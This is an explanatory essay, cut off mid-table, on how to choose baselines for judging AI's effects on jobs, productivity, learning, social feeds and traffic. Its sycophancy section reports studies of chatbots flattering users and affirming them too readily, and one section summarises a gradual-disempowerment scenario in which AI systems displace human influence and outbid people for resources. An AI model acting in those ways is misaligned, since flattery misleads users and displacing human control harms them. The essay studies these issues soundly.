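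| Data and period | Relative employment, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Payroll, 2018–19 to mid-2026 | 17 lower |
| Payroll, mid-2020 to mid-2026 | 30 lower |
| Payroll, November 2022 to mid-2026 | 18 lower |
| The same, adjusted for education | 9 lower |
| Payroll, 2022 to 2024 | 13 lower |
| National survey, 2022 to 2024 | 2 lower |
| National survey, 2022 to 2024, only education, health and public administration | about 25 higher |

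None of the payroll rows extends the earlier trend, and extending it can change the sign of the estimated effect. Exposed occupations lost 13 points of relative employment in the 29 months between mid-2020 and November 2022. At that pace they would have lost another 19 by June 2026, slightly more than they actually lost, so an analyst who extends the trend would conclude that AI had no effect or a slightly positive one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a good reason not to extend it. The unwinding of a boom should stop once employment returns to its old level, and this decline continued for more than three years after that. Their argument assumes the earlier fall was such an unwinding. If exposed jobs were already in a longer decline that the pandemic had interrupted, extending the trend might be reasonable.

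Several studies find that conditions in AI-exposed jobs were worsening before ChatGPT's release. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment by occupation. The risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT came out. They also found, using millions of LinkedIn profiles, that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had, and that this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. An analysis on Liberty Street Economics likewise found that the gap in job advertisements opened before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023.

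In *Looking for the Ladder*, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates. They point out that advertisements for the most exposed jobs peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of rate rises in forty years. They doubt that companies could have rebuilt their work around a new chatbot within six months, when the business version of ChatGPT did not come out until August 2023. They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody and lays nobody off for a year, its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by 25% while every other age group keeps its size.

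Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that, by the one available measure, occupations exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is sensitive to rates but less exposed to AI. In the August 2026 data, adjusting for this sensitivity changes the estimated decline only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work. But the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

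They conceded part of the point about timing. After they controlled for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, the decline became significant only in 2024. This weakens the case that AI caused the losses of 2022 and 2023, but it also removes the objection that companies could not have adopted AI so quickly.

The flat gap in job advertisements since 2023 and the widening gap in employment may also be compatible. If hiring drops and stays low, the number of employed people under 26 keeps falling for about four years, until everyone in that group was hired under the new conditions. A single lasting fall in hiring around 2023 would therefore widen the employment gap until about 2027, after which the gap would level off. If the gap is still widening well after that, something must be reducing hiring further.

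Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9, which is a bigger change than adjusting for interest rates makes. The pandemic may have damaged the skills of recent graduates, or demand for graduates may have fallen for some other reason unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge taught in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The payroll data cannot distinguish the AI explanation from the others.

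Studies with other comparison groups disagree too. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant relative rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026. Graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so anyone who compared that summer with the spring before it could have mistaken a seasonal rise for an effect of AI.

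Their finding is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a warehouse counts as employed in their data, and as one fewer worker in an exposed job in the payroll study. AI may also affect both of their comparison groups. If disappointed graduates take jobs from people without degrees, unemployment could rise equally in both groups, leaving the difference at zero.

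Other evidence is just as mixed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard, using difference-in-differences, found that AI adoption was not the main driver of falling employment among the young in Denmark. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, but that total employment at firms that use AI heavily is no different from other firms'. Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* uses US government data and finds that hiring of young workers in exposed industries dropped just when ChatGPT came out, but it also finds some evidence of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic.

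Young people in occupations exposed to AI have probably done worse than other young workers since 2022, and AI has probably contributed since 2024. How much it contributed is unknown, and the payroll figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* describes the effect on total unemployment as slight so far.

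### Output per hour

Productivity, the output of an hour's work, gives a different result, which also depends on the trend chosen. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity outside farming grew by 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026, up from 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. If the slower pace had continued, output per hour would now be about 3.7% lower than it is. But average growth since 1947 is also 2.1% a year, so productivity is no higher now than it would be if it had followed that longer trend since 2019.

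A later starting date can even produce a loss. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* puts productivity growth at 2.7% a year from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. Productivity grew 2.1% over the following year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Someone who thinks AI only became good enough to matter at work in late 2025 could take the 2.7% as the earlier trend and conclude that productivity is 0.6% below it. Dating deployment to ChatGPT's release would instead count most of that 2.7% as growth under AI.

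Growth in a single quarter can't show whether AI has moved productivity off its earlier trend. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6% in the third, the latter reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). AI is very unlikely to have become more than twice as useful between those two quarters.

AI can also raise total output before anyone gets much use from it. Wiseman reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) that the economy grew at a 3.4% annual rate in the third quarter, and investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. A company that fills a data centre with computers adds to investment right away, even if the computers never improve anyone's life.

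Output per hour also doesn't show who receives the output. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.2% while hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1%. Workers' share of output fell to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If welfare is the average across people, owners' gains count too, but an extra dollar probably improves a wealthy shareholder's life less than a cashier's. Welfare could therefore be below its trend even when productivity is above trend.

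### Is the past a fair standard?

Even a trend known exactly may be the wrong baseline. The philosopher Thomas Pogge gives the example of the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South. Black Americans were better off under these laws than under slavery, but the laws still did them enormous harm. Extending the trend from the years of slavery would build the injustice of slavery into the baseline. The starting date also matters. Compared with the early 1870s, when Black men in the South could vote and some held office, the laws that followed were a clear loss. Pogge thinks institutions should be compared with feasible alternatives.

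The same worry applies to AI wherever the past was bad. If a country's poorest patients had no doctor and no prospect of getting one, even a carelessly built medical chatbot could leave them better off than they were before, and better off than the trend would have left them. That benefit would do little to excuse the carelessness.

Some philosophers nevertheless defend the past as the baseline for harm. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) starts from the view that an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off, and defends a version in which "worse off" means worse off than before. On this account, a doctor who slows a patient's decline does no harm, because the disease, not the doctor, causes the patient to be worse off. But the account does not count the boy whose mother's drug stopped his recovery as harmed, since he is no worse off than before. A trend baseline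 easily counts him as harmed, because he would otherwise have kept recovering.

The boy's problem arises on a large scale among young workers. The payroll gap comes from reduced hiring, so many of those affected never had the job. A graduate who was out of work in May and is still out of work in December is no worse off than before. If AI is the reason, it seems wrong to say that the graduate has lost nothing, and only a comparison with what would have happened without it captures the loss. The past works well as a baseline for workers who are laid off, because they can prove what their situation was.

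In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh counts a person as harmed if they are worse off or if they are badly off. This includes people who are badly off but not worse off by any comparison. A graduate who can't pay the rent would qualify even if graduates had always struggled to pay it. But people can be badly off for reasons unrelated to AI, so a judgement about AI still needs a comparison.

### When the gains come first

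A trend comparison also needs an end date. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, makes the clearest case for why that date matters. It argues that economies, cultures and states are currently fairly well aligned with what people want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' labour has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, that reason weakens.

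This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't, and the winners can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. At first people may grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. Later they may reach *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. By then they may have too little influence to reverse it.

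As a hypothetical example of comparing income with a trend, suppose that people's income starts at 100 and would have grown by 2% a year without AI. With AI, total output grows by 6% a year, but people's share of it falls steadily from 100% to zero over fifty years.

| Year | Total output | Share reaching people | People's income | Trend | Compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 179 | 80% | 143 | 122 | 18% above |
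| 20 | 321 | 60% | 192 | 149 | 29% above |
| 30 | 574 | 40% | 230 | 181 | 27% above |
| 40 | 1,029 | 20% | 206 | 221 | 7% below |
| 48 | 1,639 | 4% | 66 | 259 | 75% below |

People are better off than the trend for 38 years, and their income keeps rising until about year 33. An evaluator in year 20 would correctly find a large benefit so far. Over the full fifty years, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Over any longer period people are worse off, because the trend would have kept rising and they now have nothing.

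The result depends heavily on the assumption that the share never stops falling. If it settled at 40% in year 30, from then on people's income would grow by 6% a year and stay above the trend. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep an income through owning capital, government redistribution or a universal basic income. But they worry that these protections depend on political influence, which people would be losing at the same time. That seems plausible in a society where human work has become worthless, but much less certain in one where people still do a good part of the work. Voters who see their share shrinking could also act while they still have the power to.

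Their starting premise is also open to question. Someone who thinks governments and markets already serve most people badly would expect less from the old trend and see less to lose in departing from it. But even a mediocre trend is better than the outcome in the last row of the table.

An evaluator in year 20 cannot tell from income alone which of these futures is coming, because income is the same in both until year 30. Workers' share of output might give an earlier warning, and in the United States it is at a record low. That low is consistent with the first stage of gradual disempowerment, but also with temporarily high profits.

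## Are people worse off than they would be with better-designed AI?

An analyst using the redesign baseline compares three cases: no AI, the AI that companies deployed, and a version built differently for the same purpose. Suppose a homework chatbot saves a pupil time worth 10 points of welfare but reduces the pupil's learning by an amount worth 6 points. A redesigned chatbot that gives hints instead of answers saves time worth 8 points and reduces learning by an amount worth 1 point. The pupil is 4 points better off with the deployed chatbot than with none, but 3 points worse off than with the redesigned one.

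A deployed product is in this middle position whenever it does more good than harm and a redesign would remove more harm than good. A company can then defend the product by citing its net benefit, a critic can attack it by citing the net gain from a redesign, and both will have calculated correctly. But the order can change. If the lost learning amounted to 12 points, the deployed chatbot would be worse than no chatbot, and a clumsy redesign could be worse than either.

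### Chatbots and learning

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. About fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they sat a closed-book exam without AI. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

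The classes differed only in how they practised. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Its instructions also contained correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the score in each AI row is the average without AI plus the estimated effect of that tool.

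| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than pupils with no AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group with no AI. The GPT Tutor group's exam result was statistically indistinguishable from no AI, so the redesign avoided nearly all of the harm but added no learning. The pupils misjudged both tools. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

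GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but its logical errors had no clear effect on pupils' later scores on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. A more accurate chatbot would still change the practice results. Their estimates imply that on problems GPT-4 never got wrong, GPT Base would raise practice scores by 0.36, slightly more than GPT Tutor. Today's models rarely get high-school maths wrong, so an evaluator who looked only at practice scores might now prefer GPT Base, even though pupils learn less with it.

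Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and allowed about half of them to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, though the evidence for that gap is weaker. Across 14 other experiments with various AI tools, Contractor and Reyes find an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

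The effect of AI help seems to depend a lot on what people ask for. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults fraction problems with or without help from GPT-5, then took the help away. In the larger of two such experiments, the group given GPT-5 solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for the group that worked alone. Within the GPT-5 group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use GPT-5, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the people, although both kinds of user had done about equally well on an earlier test.

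Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards better ways of using the same tool, such as by giving them written advice or prompting the chatbot to withhold answers. Scores rose in four, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In short study sessions, then, people often learn more with an ordinary chatbot than with no AI, but less than they would if they used the same chatbot well.

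Real homework has no fixed duration, however, so students can use AI to finish early. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students took up AI, they spent 30% less time on homework and scored 18% higher on it, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The study's difference-in-differences method assumes that these students would otherwise have kept pace with those who had not taken up AI. If that is right, they learned less with ordinary chatbots than they would have with no AI.

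A plausible redesign can also fail. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) expected university students to learn more if they had to read for ten minutes before an AI tutor became available. Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with only the textbook, while those who had to wait scored 0.13 above, a difference that could be due to chance. The students who waited sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available, which may have interrupted their reading.

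The University of Maryland built an AI tutor on materials that its instructors selected. The provost asked for a trial before offering it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in other sections of the same course. Students with the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Students in the other sections could presumably still use ChatGPT, so the trial may have compared the new tutor with ordinary chatbots as much as with no AI.

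### Chatbots that flatter

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and reported that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The gap may be larger. The Decoder describes the chart for everyday advice questions as showing models 38 to 55 percentage points above a human rate of 39%, which would mean the average model affirmed users about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people. However, the human responses came from strangers, who Tappin notes were advice columnists and mostly anonymous Reddit users.

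The finding of harm comes from a different comparison, between two chatbots. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right than the other group, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

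Tappin points out that one of the non-sycophantic chatbots had instructions to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore measure the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval. The effects of a chatbot that sensibly weighed both sides of a quarrel would probably fall somewhere in between.

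They also can't show harm relative to talking with a friend, because no participant talked to one. The reported percentages imply that participants rated how right they were at about 5.2 on a seven-point scale after the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after the other. The sycophantic chatbot made them more self-righteous than a friend would have if a frank friend would have left them at 4.5, but less so if a more loyal one would have left them at 5.5.

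In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed people AI-written replies and told some participants that a person had written the replies. This did not significantly change how right people felt, although they trusted the supposed human more. A friend who says what the chatbot says may therefore have much the same effect, but we would still need to know how often friends say it. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, and someone who was in the right may lose nothing by not apologising. The study is still good evidence for a developer choosing between two ways to train a chatbot, because the developer controls the training but not what users' friends say.

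### Feeds ranked in different ways

Social media companies were using AI to rank posts years before ChatGPT, mostly to increase engagement (clicks, replies and time spent). The obvious alternative is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some Facebook and Instagram users to such a feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). These users spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party, did not detectably change.

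*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on X, formerly Twitter. Over seven weeks in 2023, users who switched from the chronological feed to the engagement-ranked one moved towards more conservative opinions on several issues, but users who switched the other way did not move back. The ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Turning a ranking off is therefore a different baseline from never having had it, and an experiment that only turned it off would have found no effect on these opinions.

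A chronological feed is also a crude redesign, since it discards what ranking does well along with what it does badly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower change that left the rest of X's ranking in place. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them down the feed for some users and up for others. People who saw fewer such posts warmed towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more cooled by a similar amount.

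Two points is a small change, though it came after only ten days. These experiments all changed the feeds of only a few users, so people who wrote posts still had an incentive to write for the old ranking. Changing the ranking for everyone might have a larger effect. Less hostility is also only a rough sign of welfare, since a user who enjoys political fights may like the calmer feed less.

### Acemoglu on the direction of AI

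In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo apply a redesign baseline to AI as a whole. They argue that AI can either take over tasks that people do or create new tasks for them, for example by helping teachers fit lessons to each pupil. Automation takes work away from some people, but if it makes production much cheaper, the extra spending creates work elsewhere. Workers fare worst with "so-so" technology, which is just good enough to replace them but saves very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo think that companies put too much effort into automation, so workers can be worse off than they would be if companies pursued feasible ways for AI to complement them, even if total output grows.

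Taxes are one reason a company might automate a job that a worker could do with fewer resources. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxes labour at roughly 25–33% and equipment and software at roughly 5–10%. Suppose a worker would do a job for $85 before tax and a machine would do it for $100. With taxes of 30% and 5%, the worker costs the company $110.50 and the machine $105, so the company buys the machine.

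Other economists doubt that anyone can cleanly separate AI that replaces workers from AI that complements them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Do we want less automation?*, argue that automating one person's skill often increases what other people can do. London taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill and let many people without it drive for a living. Policymakers who wanted to favour technology that complements workers would have had to decide which workers to help. Brynjolfsson, in *The Turing Trap* (2022), is closer to Acemoglu and thinks that engineers, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to replace people. The payroll study he later co-wrote gives this some support, since young workers lost ground mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. But the same chatbot can draft a junior lawyer's memo or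 check the lawyer's own draft, so whether it replaces or complements workers depends partly on employers, whom its designers don't control.

Acemoglu's argument seems stronger as a case against particular policies than as an estimate of harm. A government could tax labour and machines more equally, and economists could then study the effects. But nobody has measured how people would fare if AI development as a whole were directed at complementing workers.

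### Which redesigns may count

If any imaginable redesign could serve as the baseline, every product would count as harmful, because someone can always imagine a better one. Three conditions of feasibility matter for products in particular: developers could have known of the redesign at the time, they could have afforded it, and users would have accepted it.

Any homework chatbot on sale today could meet the first condition by giving hints instead of answers. Cost varies more. For GPT Tutor, teachers had to write out solutions and common mistakes for each practice problem, which would be expensive to do for every subject in every country. But in Gallegos, just advising students on how to use a course assistant raised exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations.

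The hardest condition to meet is often that people accept the better design. People in the sycophancy experiments said they were about 13% more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools, where pupils seldom used an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. The median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days, and the gains were similar to those from the same practice platform without AI. Pupils may be especially reluctant to use such a tutor if their classmates have a chatbot that gives them the answers.

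Developers can make a redesign more attractive, or give people a reason to use it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of over 6,000 pupils, some of whom had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, so copying one answer was not enough to advance. Under that rule, pupils with an AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher than pupils without it on one type of question they had practised a week earlier, a result at the edge of statistical significance.

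US product liability law has a detailed version of these conditions. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the *reasonable alternative design* test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A design is defective if the seller could have reduced the foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative must have been available at the time of sale, though the injured person doesn't have to build a prototype. Courts also weigh its cost, any loss of usefulness and any new dangers it would create. Because the test compares the product with a safer design, a carmaker can't defend a badly placed fuel tank by showing that drivers are better off than they would be without cars.

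The homework chatbot can show how the weighing works, although product liability covers injury and damaged property, not poor exam results. Suppose that a redesign costs the company $3 for each of its present users. For each pupil who uses it, it takes away $2 worth of convenience and prevents, on average, $8 worth of failed exams. If everyone accepts it, the gain is 8 − 2 − 3 = $3 a pupil. If a share *q* of pupils leaves for an unrestricted chatbot and fares as before, the gain per original user is

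6(1 − *q*) − 3 dollars,

which is negative once more than half of them leave. The redesign would then fail as a baseline for judging this company, although it might succeed if every company had to adopt it.

Some courts have rejected the requirement that claimants prove a reasonable alternative design. In *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co.* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court objected that it would force injured people to hire experts even when a jury could see the defect for itself. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California has let claimants win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Putting that burden on the manufacturer matters a great deal for chatbots, because a user can hardly show what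 a differently trained model would have replied, while the company can train one and test it.

The Connecticut court also objected that the test could excuse a very dangerous product merely because nobody knew how to make a safer one. The *Restatement* includes an exception, expected to be rare, for designs so dangerous and of so little use that no reasonable person would sell them. A product like that is better compared with a world in which nobody sells it.

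## Are people worse off than they would be if the AI systems were coordinated?

An AI system can serve its own user perfectly and still leave people worse off once everyone has one. In the two-road example, each assistant found its user the fastest route, yet the average journey took 50 minutes when 42 was possible. With everyone on the side road, a driver who moved to the highway would lose 10 minutes and save the other drivers a combined 50 minutes. No assistant suggests the move because each considers only its own user's time, rather than everyone's, as the joint plan in the coordination baseline does.

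### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much people lose in this way:

price of anarchy = total cost in the worst stable outcome ÷ lowest possible total cost.

An outcome is stable if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. On the two roads, the ratio of journey time in the stable outcome to journey time with coordination is 50/42, or about 1.19, so journeys take about 19% longer than they need to. A ratio of 1 would mean that coordination couldn't improve the outcome. The ratio can be much larger in other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma described by Sourbut and colleagues, where two agents that show restraint get 99 times as much as two that grab. In traffic, if the time on every road rises in a straight line with the number of drivers, the ratio can't exceed 4/3, however large the network.

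Roughgarden and Tardos discovered this limit, and Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give a short proof. Let *e* be the number of drivers on a road in the stable outcome and *o* the number in the best one. The road takes *T*(*e*) = *me* + *b* minutes, where neither *m* nor *b* is negative. Now freeze all journey times at their stable levels. Every driver is already on the quickest route at those times, so moving drivers to the best arrangement could not lower the total:

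Σ *T*(*e*) · *e* ≤ Σ *T*(*e*) · *o*,

where each sum runs over all roads. The right-hand side uses the wrong times for the best arrangement, and on each road the error is

[*T*(*e*) − *T*(*o*)] · *o* = *m*(*e* − *o*)*o*.

For a given *e*, this is largest when *o* is half of *e*, where it equals *me*²/4. That is at most a quarter of *T*(*e*) · *e*, so the stable total is at most the best total plus a quarter of the stable total. Three quarters of the stable total is therefore at most the best total, which means the stable total is at most 4/3 of the best total.

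If travel times on the two roads stayed fixed at 50 and 60 minutes, moving 40% of drivers to the highway would give an average of 54 minutes. The true average for that split is 42 minutes, so assuming fixed times overstates it by 12 minutes, just under a quarter of the uncoordinated average of 50. The ratio of the uncoordinated average to the best possible average would be exactly 4/3 if the highway took 50 minutes instead of 60, because an even split would then be best and would average 37.5 minutes.

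Real roads flow freely until they are nearly full and then jam, so delays don't rise in proportion to traffic. Transport engineers usually model delay as rising with the fourth power of traffic, for which the limit is 2.15. Roughgarden (2007) shows in *Routing Games* that the ratio can grow without limit as delays get steeper. But Correa and colleagues report that the largest ratio in one set of realistic road studies was 1.15, at which perfect coordination would shorten the average journey by 13%. They explain that the ratio is lower in practice because much of a rush-hour trip is time the driver would spend even on an empty road. If no road took more than 1.75 times as long as when empty, which was the average for Los Angeles in 2005, their formula would lower the limit from 2.15 to about 1.30.

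### Braess's paradox

In the two-road example, the assistants at least improved on the situation before them. But the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered an example in which a new route makes every driver's trip longer. The version here multiplies Roughgarden's numbers by 40 to convert them to minutes.

Drivers cross a city by one of two routes, each with its own narrow bridge and wide road. The northern route starts with the bridge, and the southern route starts with the wide road. A wide road always takes 40 minutes. A bridge takes 40 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. Half the drivers choose each route, so every trip takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes.

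Then route assistants find a back street that joins the two bridges and takes almost no time. A driver who uses it crosses both bridges and avoids both wide roads, a trip that would take 20 + 20 = 40 minutes in the old traffic. Drivers switch until everyone is on the new route. Each bridge now carries all of the traffic, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back, since either of the old routes would also take 80 minutes.

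The best possible plan is still the old one, in which nobody uses the back street, so the price of anarchy is 80/60, or 4/3 again. The assistants have made every driver's trip 20 minutes longer than it was before and than it would be with coordination. A driver who gave up the assistant would be no better or worse off, so the amount people would pay to keep theirs doesn't reflect this harm.

### The choice of zero

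The price of anarchy depends on which costs the analyst includes. Suppose every commuter also drives for an hour to reach the point where the two roads split. If that hour is counted, the average trip takes 110 minutes with the assistants and 102 with the best split, and the price of anarchy falls from 1.19 to 1.08. No driver has changed route, and the average trip with the assistants is still 8 minutes longer than with the best split.

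In *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) propose measuring savings from the travel time at which a traveller would give up the trip. If that time is 90 minutes, the best split saves the average driver 90 − 42 = 48 minutes and the assistants save 90 − 50 = 40, for a ratio of 1.2. Adding the extra hour to every travel time, including the 90 minutes, leaves the ratio at 1.2.

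This removes the arbitrary offset, but it requires knowing how long a journey would make people stay at home. If drivers would give up at 70 minutes, the ratio is 28/20 = 1.4, and if they would give up at 170, it is 128/120, or about 1.07. The difference between the two averages is 8 minutes whatever the cutoff. A difference is therefore safer than a ratio for judging how much people lose, although it can't be compared across cities with very different journeys.

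The answer also depends on the rule for combining people's welfare. Shilov and colleagues give an example with two travellers, one who cares more about time and one who cares more about money. If they add the two travellers' savings, the roads work better without a toll (a ratio of 1.055, where lower is better) than with one (1.086). If they multiply the savings, which suits cases where nobody can put two people's preferences on a common scale, the roads work better with the toll (1.057) than without it (1.134). If they count only the worse-off traveller, the ratio is 1.143 with or without the toll. In their simulation of 14,178 trips in Zurich, raising the toll over part of the tested range made traffic considerably more efficient when they added savings. When they counted only the worst-off traveller, no toll in that range did better than having none.

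### Navigation services that spread traffic out

In simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, Cornacchia and colleagues found the crowding that these models predict. In every city and with every navigation service, the recommended routes covered fewer roads as more drivers followed them.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in which Google tried a small amount of coordination in ten American cities. In each city, researchers picked roughly 100 stretches of road that were often congested. On some days Google Maps worked as usual, and on others it steered drivers away from those stretches whenever another route would take about as long. Because the whole city switched on the same days, the researchers could measure the effect on all traffic, including drivers who don't use the app.

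The change altered the recommended route for under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic, they rose by 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes a report in SFGate, reports that travel times fell by 0.7%, and that speeds rose by 4.6% in places such as Los Angeles where the researchers targeted highways.

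These gains are small and came from a very light intervention, but they are unusually good evidence because both sides of the comparison were observed. They show that ordinary Google Maps leaves drivers slightly worse off than a version that spreads them out. Ordinary Google Maps may still be much better than not having it at all. In a simulation of Salt Lake City with traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, Tomkins and Tsogsuren, also of Google, estimated that Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time.

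Nobody has tested full coordination on real streets, so estimates of what it would save come from simulations. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González simulated central routing that gave varying weight to the social good and found that a moderate weight was enough to save a significant amount of time. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) reports that routing coordinated by language models greatly reduced congestion at the worst spots in a simulated New York, compared with a standard shortest-path method. Commercial services already steer around some jams, so the gain over them would probably be smaller.

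Alexandre Bayen, who worked on the Google experiment, told SFGate that if such a scheme worked too well, more people would start driving and the congestion would return. The extra trips are worth something to the people who make them, so some benefit could remain even if the time savings disappeared. Google declined to say whether it had told drivers or city authorities about the experiment.

### Prices and the question of whose welfare

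Coordination helps drivers as a group, but coordination among sellers can hurt their buyers. Suppose a product costs $20 to make and buyers want 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. Buyers' gain is the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay.

| What sets the price | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
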